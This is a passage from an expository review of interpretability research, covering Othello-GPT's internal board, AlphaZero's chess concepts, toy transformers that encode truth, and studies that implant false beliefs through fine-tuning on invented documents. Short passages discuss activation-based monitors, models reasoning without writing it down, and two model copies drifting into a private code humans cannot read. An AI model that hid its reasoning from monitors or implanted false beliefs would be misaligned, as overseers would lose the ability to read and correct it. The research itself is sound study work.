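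Balasubramanian and Feizi doubt that trained tools have found much that is new. They gave a language model a searchable store of 26 million activations, each with the text that produced it. To interpret an unfamiliar activation, the model looked up similar ones, guessed what their texts had in common, built a direction for that guess, removed it from the activation and searched again with the remainder. This method listed the main subjects of a passage better than a sparse autoencoder and a trained translator did, and it required no training. It initially did poorly on legislation because the store contained few legal texts. The comparison did not include translators that learn by reconstruction, but it gives reason to ask whether tools of this type mostly return themes from text they have already seen.

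Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from seeking a complete account of how networks work, which had proved difficult, to research that could help with safety within about 18 months. The team was finding it feasible to translate models' internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not think they are reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team changed direction partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

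A tool that translates a model's activations into words is limited by its vocabulary, especially for distinctions that nobody has named. The clearest case is the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the researchers estimate how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer at current and later positions in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. This gives a ranked list of the words that an activation disposes the model to say. In its basic form, the lens has one direction for each item in the model's vocabulary, and most of the model's internal features lie outside the part of the activations that these directions pick out. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked the part the lens picks out, Claude could still hold a normal conversation but lost its more complex reasoning. So a good deal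 of competent behaviour depends on states that the lens has no word for. Some of these states may need a phrase instead of a word, and the researchers describe extensions for that.

A translator that writes whole sentences can describe a distinction it has no word for. It could describe red27 as "slightly more orange than the last chip", and a second copy of the model might reconstruct the activation quite well from that. But the reward depends only on reconstruction, so the two copies could also settle on a private code in which, say, "velvet" stood for a distinction that English does not mark. The translator would then have a name for the distinction, but a human reader would misunderstand it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both copies from ordinary summaries and penalise descriptions that drift too far from normal writing. This keeps the text readable, but it also discourages the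 translator from inventing words for unnamed distinctions.

The reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so 20% to 40% is lost in translating them into language and back. Much of that may be noise or unimportant detail. But researchers can subtract each reconstruction from the original activation and test whether the remainder still separates cases that the model treats differently. If it does, the model is using something that the description left out.

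## Game-playing networks that have no words: Othello-GPT and AlphaZero

When a probe finds a distinction in a language model, it is hard to know how much of that distinction comes from the words in the training text. Othello-GPT avoids this problem because it was not trained on text. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules.

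In Othello, two players take turns putting black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square after the last move.

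### Reading and editing a hidden board

Othello-GPT is a small eight-layer transformer. Its vocabulary has 60 symbols, one for each square outside the centre four. It receives the moves so far and outputs a probability for every possible next move. The symbols start out as unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn even that C4 is next to C5.

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Before training, the move it ranked first was illegal 93.29% of the time, and afterwards 0.01% of the time. They also trained a version on data that excluded every game opening at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%, so it could not have relied on memorised games.

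To look for a board inside the network, the researchers trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer. The researchers then tried nonlinear probes, which are small networks with a hidden layer of their own:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂h))

Here h is the list of activations, W₁ and W₂ are weights that the probe learns, and softmax turns the results into three probabilities. In the seventh layer these probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. On a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights, they were wrong 26.2% of the time.

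However, a nonlinear probe can do some computing itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the probe, rather than the model, worked out the board state. The copy with random weights partly addresses this, because the probes did badly on it even though it received the same moves. But that comparison cannot show that the network uses the board state.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They adjusted them in small steps until the probe classified a chosen square differently, for example as black instead of white. They repeated the edit in each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the old colour from unedited activations. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions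 averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edits.

In another 1,000 cases, no legal game can reach the altered board, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are the best evidence in the experiment, because the network cannot have learned which moves go with a board that never occurs in its training data.

Beckmann and Queloz use a story to explain why this is evidence of an internal board. In the story, you are playing Othello and hear calls that nearly always name legal next moves. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches your board, and conclude that the caller is tracking the game. The editing experiment is like moving one seed and hearing the calls change to match.

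### Why probes for "black or white" did poorly

Linear probes can recover the board accurately from Othello-GPT when the discs are labelled relative to the player about to move. Li and colleagues had used the labels "black" and "white", and they concluded from the failure of linear probes that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead used "mine" for discs that belong to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's discs. The accuracy of linear probes on the same network rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

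A short game shows how the two sets of labels differ. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White answers at C4, which traps the disc on D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it white. Black then plays D3, which traps the disc on D4 between D3 and D5 and turns it black again.

| Moves so far | Player to move | Colour of D5 | Label of D5 | Colour of D4 | Label of D4 |
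|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | White | black | yours | black | yours |
| C5, C4 | Black | black | mine | white | yours |
| C5, C4, D3 | White | black | yours | black | yours |

D5 stays black throughout, but its label changes with every move. D4 changes colour twice and keeps the same label, because each time it belongs to the player who has just moved.

This explains why linear probes for colour failed. Let m be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The colour is then

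c = m × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose the activations encode m and t. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + k, and check whether it is positive. It has to be positive for both kinds of black disc, where m and t are both 1 or both −1. Adding those two sums gives 2k, so k must be positive. It also has to be negative for both kinds of white disc, where m and t have opposite signs. Those two sums also add up to 2k, so k must be negative. No linear probe can meet both requirements, even though m and t together settle the colour completely. A probe with a hidden layer can in effect multiply m by t, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

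The linear probe's 75% accuracy for black and white is no evidence that Othello-GPT keeps track of captures. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on simple facts about the moves, without using Othello-GPT. The richest set of facts included who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but ignored every capture. A classifier with only these facts was right about 80% of the time, which is better than the probe. For "mine" and "yours", a classifier that ignored captures scored 81% and the linear probe scored 99%, which is 92% of the possible improvement over the classifier.

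Distinguishing "mine" from "yours" suits the network's task because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players. If the network used colour, it would need one version of the rule for Black and another for White. Nanda and colleagues also studied the network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that gather information from earlier in the input, and found some that attended only to every other move. Some of these followed the moves of the player whose turn it was, and others followed the opponent's.

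The network predicts both players' moves, and the state that researchers call "mine" means only that a disc belongs to whoever moves next. The label does not imply that the network has a sense of self or takes a side.

The new labels also made steering much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations at each layer to push a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they switched the owner of a disc, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as with the earlier method of repeated small adjustments. When they removed a disc from the internal board, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

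Othello-GPT is thus a real example of a network using different categories from the researchers'. Someone who used only linear probes for colour would have concluded that it hardly tracks who owns each square, although it does so almost perfectly. The same could happen with honesty. When a language model writes dialogue for two characters who disagree, it might track whether each line matches what the speaker believes. A linear probe trained to tell true lines from false ones could miss this.

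### One board or many local rules

Three labels for each of 64 squares give 192 directions. If these were unrelated, the network's states for "D5 is mine" and "D4 is mine" would have nothing in common. That would bear on whether the network meets the generality constraint, which requires separable abilities that can recombine.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for common parts. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each of the three labels. It converts the network's activations into a table of numbers B, which changes with the position, and scores each combination of square and label by

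score = rᵀ B f

The vector for "mine" is therefore the same for every square. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. The learned vectors for the squares formed a curved surface that reflected the rows and columns of the board, although neither the network nor the probe was given the arrangement of the squares.

The accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe of this form can work even if the squares share little. If the vectors for squares have 64 dimensions, the probe can reproduce any set of 64 linear probes, related or not. The version that Lee and colleagues used in their editing tests had 52 dimensions.

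The editing tests are more convincing. Lee and colleagues changed several squares at once by adding the edits together, and the network's predictions still matched the altered board almost perfectly. Edits made with ordinary linear probes combined just as well. So the network can use the states of different squares in new combinations, however it represents them.

Some researchers suspect that the network has learned many local rules, each for a few squares, rather than a unified model of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule, which Lin and colleagues had found in a neuron in an early layer. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule will sometimes be wrong, because the move to A4 may have captured discs in another direction.

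To find out how common such rules are, Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree predicts the neuron's activation from a short series of questions, such as whether E2 is empty and whether D1 is "yours". In the layer they numbered 5, short trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the corresponding trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

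The researchers also switched off the neurons linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the probability the network gave the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal. This happened in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but in most cases the network could still predict the move without them.

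The internal board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this happened more often towards the end of the game. This suggests that the network does not always work out the board before the legal moves. It may be able to use a shortcut when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board in 1,000 late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network had not stopped using it.

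A network can follow local rules and still have an internal board. The rules describe how the network works out who owns each square, and the editing experiments show that later layers use the result. The evidence for an internal board also extends beyond one network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticises the earlier probing, but its own tests on seven families of language model support the hypothesis that such models learn the board.

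The rules do count against the stronger claim that Othello-GPT has a single concept of capture. A person who understands capture applies one rule to every line on the board, while Othello-GPT seems to have many partial versions of that rule, each for particular squares. It registers which discs a move has captured, and Nanda and colleagues could change its predictions by altering that state, but neither finding shows that it has one general concept.

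### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a system from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Unlike Othello-GPT, it receives the board position directly, has the rules built in and is trained to win. Its neural network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result, and a search procedure uses these to explore possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero was not trained on human games, so if it tracks a human chess concept, it cannot have learned that concept from people.

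In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for such concepts. They wrote 116 concepts as computer functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Some are simple, such as whether the player to move has both bishops, and others are scores for things like king safety. For each concept, they trained probes at every layer of the network and at many points in its training, using 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games.

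Many concepts were easy to predict from the trained network's activations but hard to predict from the raw position or from an untrained network. For many of them, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of the million training steps and then rose quickly. The researchers also used the concepts to predict the network's estimate of the game's result. The total value of the pieces mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility mattered later. The weights for individual pieces approached the values that human players use. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing these results. He also thought that it had learned the value of pieces before the safety of the king.

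McGrath and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their evidence that the network uses these concepts is only correlational. The network may not use every distinction that probes can read. For example, probes could read a Stockfish score called imbalance from the early layers but not from the last layer before the network's outputs, and the score contributed almost nothing to predictions of the network's estimate.

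Some human labels also fitted AlphaZero less well as it improved. Stockfish's measure of threats, for example, became easier to read from the network at first, then harder. In 12 positions, the probe for Stockfish's total score rated White's position far higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish handles such captures in its search, whereas AlphaZero's network apparently looks a little way ahead by itself. When the researchers broke down the activations without using labels, they could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

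### Chess concepts with no human name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, set out to find what human labels miss. They collected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, on the theory that such positions involve something the network learned late. AlphaZero's search provides the line of play it prefers and several worse lines. For each position the researchers looked for a vector v that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

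minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, keeps most of those entries at zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, because v = 0 satisfies it as written. The researchers sometimes reversed the inequality, because a good plan may consist of avoiding something. This method finds v without requiring anyone to say what it stands for.

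Many of the resulting vectors fitted only one position or matched a familiar idea, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if this training helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

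The novelty filter compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. The researchers ran both sets through the network and tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Passing the filter shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but people could still know the idea and avoid it because they think it is bad.

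The researchers then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved 12 to 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. The players then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

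| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. The fourth player's published gain of 6 percentage points does not fit a final score of 7 out of 15. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives that player's scores as 38% and 44%, and 44% would fit 7 out of 16.

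Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant. A cruder calculation, which counts only rises and falls, gives weaker evidence. If the lessons had no effect and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, there would still be eight or more rises about one time in 20.

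The design also leaves other explanations open. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may have taught the players only to look for strange moves, though they think such experienced players are less susceptible to this. Unlike the student network, the grandmasters had no comparison with random AlphaZero positions, so the study cannot separate learning a particular concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style. The researchers call the results a proof of concept.

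It is also hard to say what the players learned. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5, provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats the bishop to e3, where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice. One player's score on this concept rose from zero to two out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but admit that it is not obvious what the positions have in common. If the player learned the concept, they learned it from examples, without a name or definition.

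### How the networks do on the five tests

Both networks pass the readability test. The result is especially clear for Othello-GPT because Garg's comparison rules out simple facts about the moves as the explanation.

Othello-GPT also uses its internal representation of the board, since editing a square in that representation changes its predictions in the way the rules require. The evidence that AlphaZero uses its concepts is weaker. In the 2023 version of their paper, Schut and colleagues changed AlphaZero's moves by amplifying concept vectors in its activations, but the evidence for the human concepts that McGrath and colleagues studied is only correlational.

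Generality is harder to judge, because each network plays only one game and we can't test whether its distinctions would carry over to anything else. Within the game, Othello-GPT's code for "mine" works throughout, including on boards that legal play could not produce, and the concepts from AlphaZero helped a student network in positions it had not trained on.

Othello-GPT meets part of the test of combination. It can represent any of the playable squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and it can use several altered squares together. This resembles the recombination that Evans required. But there is no evidence that the network can use ownership in a negation or a conditional, or for any purpose besides predicting moves. Someone with a minimal view of concepts could credit it with the concept of a disc that belongs to the player to move, while Stich would point out that this state connects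 with little else. Schut and colleagues leave for future work the question of how AlphaZero's new concepts combine in a plan.

Neither network can report what it tracks, because none of its outputs could serve as a report. Othello-GPT's symbol for C5 might count as a name for the square, but the network can output it only as a prediction that someone will play there. It has no symbol for "mine", so it cannot output a statement that C5 is "mine". An observer can learn the state of the board from its predictions, but that shows the network using the state rather than reporting it. AlphaZero likewise outputs only moves and an estimate of the result. Researchers could train a language model to describe either network's activations, but the language model would then be producing the descriptions.

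## A small transformer that separates true from false with no word for either

Honesty is about statements, which, unlike board positions, can be true or false. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on true and false statements without giving it a word for either.

Each training sequence has four symbols: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. The symbols are arbitrary, but if the subjects were countries and the attributes capitals, "France Paris Japan Tokyo" would be a true sequence. Both attributes are correct with probability ρ. Otherwise both are random draws from the whole list, as in "France Lima Japan Oslo". The network learns only to predict the next symbol. Its input doesn't label sequences as true or false, and its vocabulary has no symbol for either.

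The design reflects what Ravfogel and colleagues call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They suggest that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most writers to add that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second better.

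### Why tracking truth improves prediction

Let A be the number of possible attributes, and suppose the network has memorised the correct attribute for every subject. It now has to predict the last symbol. If it takes no account of whether the first attribute was right, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each wrong one a probability of (1 − ρ)/A. The loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the symbol that actually comes next. When A is large, the average loss is

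L₀ = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂[(1 − ρ)/A] = H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A

where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures the uncertainty about whether a sequence is true.

Now suppose the network has an internal state that registers whether the sequence is true. In a true sequence it can predict the last symbol with certainty, and the loss is zero. In a false one it does best by giving every attribute the same probability, and the loss is log₂ A. The average is

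L₁ = (1 − ρ) log₂ A

so tracking truth lowers the loss by L₀ − L₁ = H₂(ρ).

At ρ = 0.5 the gain is 1 bit, the largest possible. At ρ = 0.99 it is about 0.08 bits, with 0.0144 from true sequences and 0.0664 from the rare false ones. The main experiments used 512 attributes, so a network that ignores truth gives each wrong attribute a probability of about 0.00002 and has a loss of about 15.6 bits whenever one appears. Spreading the probability evenly over all 512 would reduce that loss to 9 bits. At ρ = 1 the gain is zero because there are no false sequences.

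The network can distinguish the two kinds of sequence from the first two symbols. If the attribute differs from the one it has memorised for that subject, the sequence is certainly false. If they match, the sequence is almost certainly true, because a random draw picks the correct attribute only one time in 512.

### How the network makes the comparison

To see how a transformer could separate true from false without a word for either, Ravfogel and colleagues studied a simplified one-layer version. Every symbol has its own coordinate in the activations, attention averages over the symbols so far, and training changes only what each symbol contributes to that average.

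After training, "France" contributes its stored answer, Paris, and subtracts France. "Paris" does the reverse: it contributes the subject it belongs to, France, and subtracts Paris. In the true sequence "France Paris", these contributions cancel. In the false sequence "France Rome" they do not, because "Rome" adds Italy and subtracts Rome, which leaves four separate terms:

−France + Paris + Italy − Rome

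The activation vector is therefore longer in a false sequence than in a true one. If α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the subject terms, and β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the attribute terms, the squared length of their combined contribution is greater in a false sequence by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

A linear probe cannot read this difference directly. "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" together contribute the same total as "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so no weighted sum can be above a cut-off for both true pairs and below it for both false ones. The same obstacle kept linear probes from reading black and white in Othello-GPT.

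Transformers also contain a step called normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard length:

N(v) = v / ‖v‖

Suppose all four strengths are 1. When the network reads the first attribute, the activations also contain a 1 for the current symbol and a 1 for its position. These two terms do not cancel, so the squared length is 2 in a true sequence. In a false one, four extra terms, each halved by the averaging, add 1/4 each and bring it to 3. Dividing by the length turns the position coordinate into 1/√2, or about 0.71, in the true sequence and 1/√3, or about 0.58, in the false one. A probe that reads only this coordinate can therefore separate true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that true and false are linearly separable in this network with normalisation but not without it.

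Normalisation also changes the network's confidence. When the network reads "Japan", it adds the stored answer, Tokyo, to the vector. In a true sequence the vector is short, so rescaling gives Tokyo a high score and most of the probability. In a false sequence rescaling leaves the scores smaller, and the answer for the first subject no longer cancels, so it ties with Tokyo. This makes the prediction much less certain, as it should be when the last symbol is random.

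### Memorisation first, separation later

In their main experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues trained the whole network, including the attention and the symbol vectors, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes with ρ = 0.99. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, the network had memorised the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1. It did so in false sequences too, where this confidence increases the loss.

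The separation between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, when the network had processed roughly a million sequences, only about 10,000 of them false. At around the same time, the network began to give the memorised attribute less probability in false sequences, which suggests that it uses the separation in its predictions. The separation came after memorisation, as expected from the mechanism, because the network needs a stored fact before it can compare anything with it.

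The fully trained network seems to rely on a similar cancellation. A subject and its correct attribute have nearly opposite values along the main direction in which the symbols' vectors vary, so they roughly cancel when attention averages them. Probes separated true from false only after normalisation. Before it, they did no better than always guessing the more common class. In four out of five runs with three layers, the network made the comparison at the first attribute and copied the result to the second subject, where the result is needed.

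Raising ρ to 0.999 delayed the separation but did not prevent it. At ρ = 1, where every training sequence is true, the stripped-down version of the network still separates true from false, because the cancelling terms arise from the way it learns to predict true sequences. The fully trained version learns to attend only to the second subject, since the first pair does not help predict the last symbol when every attribute is correct, and so it does not separate true from false. A network can therefore acquire a readable truth distinction as a by-product, but if it also learns where to attend, the distinction appears only when some of the training data is false.

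### From the toy to ordinary text

Whether this explains anything about real language models depends partly on whether falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this in documents with labels for the events they mention. About 2.1% of the events were labelled "certain-false". The chance that two events in the same document both had that label was 0.0009, about twice what it would be if the labels were independent.

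That is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the figures show that reports of things not happening cluster, not that false statements do. Annotators for *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) judged from the text alone whether each event happened. A "certain-false" event is one that the text reports as not happening, so the true sentence "The army did not surrender" would supply one. The documents also come from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*), although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. The hypothesis is still plausible, since a website that promotes one conspiracy theory often promotes others, but it needs better data.

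Ravfogel and colleagues also trained small transformers on sentences from CounterFact, a set of simple factual claims, such as where someone was born. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same type, then paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. These networks had two to nine layers and more of the standard transformer components. They also memorised the facts first and separated true from false later, almost perfectly in the last layer. This shows that the effect does not depend on artificial symbols, but not that ordinary text produces it, because the researchers deliberately grouped the sentences by truth. They also trained each network on a single type of fact, so it is unclear whether one internal state would track truth for both birthplaces and employers.

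The most direct evidence about a real model comes from Llama-3-8B. The researchers asked it to complete sentences about which language a person speaks, after other sentences of the same kind. The right answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe on the middle and later layers classified sentences as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The researchers also steered the model by adding three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, which restored some of the right answer's probability after false sentences.

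So Llama-3-8B probably uses the state that the probe reads. What the state represents is less certain, because the researchers derived the steering vector from sentences about languages and tested it on the same kind of sentence. It might represent whether a language fits a person's name or nationality rather than whether a claim is true.

Ravfogel and colleagues also followed one large model, Pythia-6.9B, through its training, using copies saved at many stages and released by its developer, the research group EleutherAI. At each stage, they measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, how much more uncertain its predictions were after false sentences than after true ones, and how accurately a probe could classify the preceding sentences as true or false.

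| Training steps | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false sentences (entropy) | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

The model learns most of its facts early, and the extra uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation has slowed. But the two phases overlap, perhaps because a real model keeps meeting new facts throughout training. The mechanism also seems different. In Pythia the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation creates it. Large models may track truth for the same reason as the toy network, even though they compute it differently.

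### The persona account

An older explanation is that models learn to recognise reliable kinds of author. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that training text comes from many sources. If truthful sources share features, a model can group them into a "persona". When it processes a new text, it infers which persona is writing and continues the text as that persona would.

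Joshi and colleagues' first piece of evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. They trained probes on the activations of Alpaca, a small chat model, as it processed each question. Before Alpaca had produced any of its answer, the probes could predict moderately well whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 65%.

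The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions. On other, factually unrelated questions, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data did not raise it, so practice at answering questions does not explain the rise. Knowing that blood type does not affect personality does not help a model answer a question about climate, so Joshi and colleagues conclude that the training changed something that governs truthfulness in general. However, they point out that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer, so a model could learn to say "no" out of habit.

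One experiment tested the role of the training data with small transformers that learned arithmetic from several imaginary authors. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning and 1 under its false one. In one version of the data, some authors were reliable on all operators and others were unreliable on all. In the other, each author was reliable on different operators. Only networks trained on the first version consistently extended an author's reliability to an operator for which they had no examples from that author. Probes could read both the true and the false answer from the activations, whichever kind of author was writing. The networks apparently compute both answers and then select one.

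Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple, measurable form of this account. The important difference is in the clues available to the network. They describe the persona account as assuming that true and false claims come with different wording, such as the formal style of an encyclopedia. Joshi and colleagues, however, leave open whether truthful authors share a style or a set of beliefs, although in their arithmetic experiments a symbol naming the author begins every line. Ravfogel and colleagues' data contain no author names or stylistic cues, so the network can detect a falsehood only by comparing it with what it has memorised.

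The accounts therefore differ about when a model can detect unreliable text. A model can pick up on style before the text contains any claim, but it needs a claim before it can compare one with memory. Alpaca's probes worked from the question alone, which favours the style account, although a question with a false assumption already contains a claim. Real models can probably use both clues. The drop in Llama-3-8B's accuracy after false sentences fits both accounts, because a model that had inferred an unreliable author would also become less accurate.

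A later experiment separates a persona's beliefs from the model's own. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible ether. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character and rescaled its truth probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. The model played the characters convincingly, but the probe's scores for falsehoods that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. Fine-tuning that instead made the model broadly misaligned moved the scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. Playing a character with false beliefs thus changes what a model writes much more than the internal state that truth probes read. If models do represent personas, those representations are largely separate from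 that state.

### Truth or agreement with memory

In Ravfogel and colleagues' data, the "true" attribute for a subject is the one that usually follows it. If the training sequences had usually paired France with Rome, the same network would have learned to treat "France Rome" as true and "France Paris" as false. Its internal state tracks whether a statement matches what the network memorised, and this coincides with truth only as far as the training data is accurate.

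Researchers can test whether the same holds in a large model by changing what it has memorised. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents written as if some false claim were true, such as that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. They trained ordinary truth probes on the fine-tuned model's activations for unrelated general-knowledge statements. These probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

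Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 true and 20 false facts in a smaller model and trained stricter probes to find a direction that separated true statements from false ones across many subjects. These probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods, missing only the most plausible ones. The model may retain some trace of the real facts, or the result may be due to the style of the invented documents, which used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

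Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a similar result with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's activations dispose it to say. When a model handled a false claim, words like "false" and "wrong" tended to appear in the list. After the model was trained on documents asserting a particular falsehood, these words no longer appeared for that falsehood but still appeared for others.

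"Memory" has to include the prompt, however. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, arguing persuasively for the false fact in the prompt also changed how the ordinary probes classified it, without any change to the model's weights. This is compatible with the small effect of role-play, because assigning a character, unlike arguing for a claim, provides no evidence that the claim is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also reports that earlier sentences often shift the output of truth probes even when they are irrelevant to the statement. This would be expected if the probes partly measure how reliable the surrounding text is, as the co-occurrence hypothesis suggests.

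If the state depends on memory, it should be clearest for facts the model knows. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) found a single direction in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B that separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.94 for common facts the model could reproduce. The AUROC was 0.79 for CounterFact claims, and the model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of them. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were just 45 pairs of common facts and they may also have been simpler sentences.

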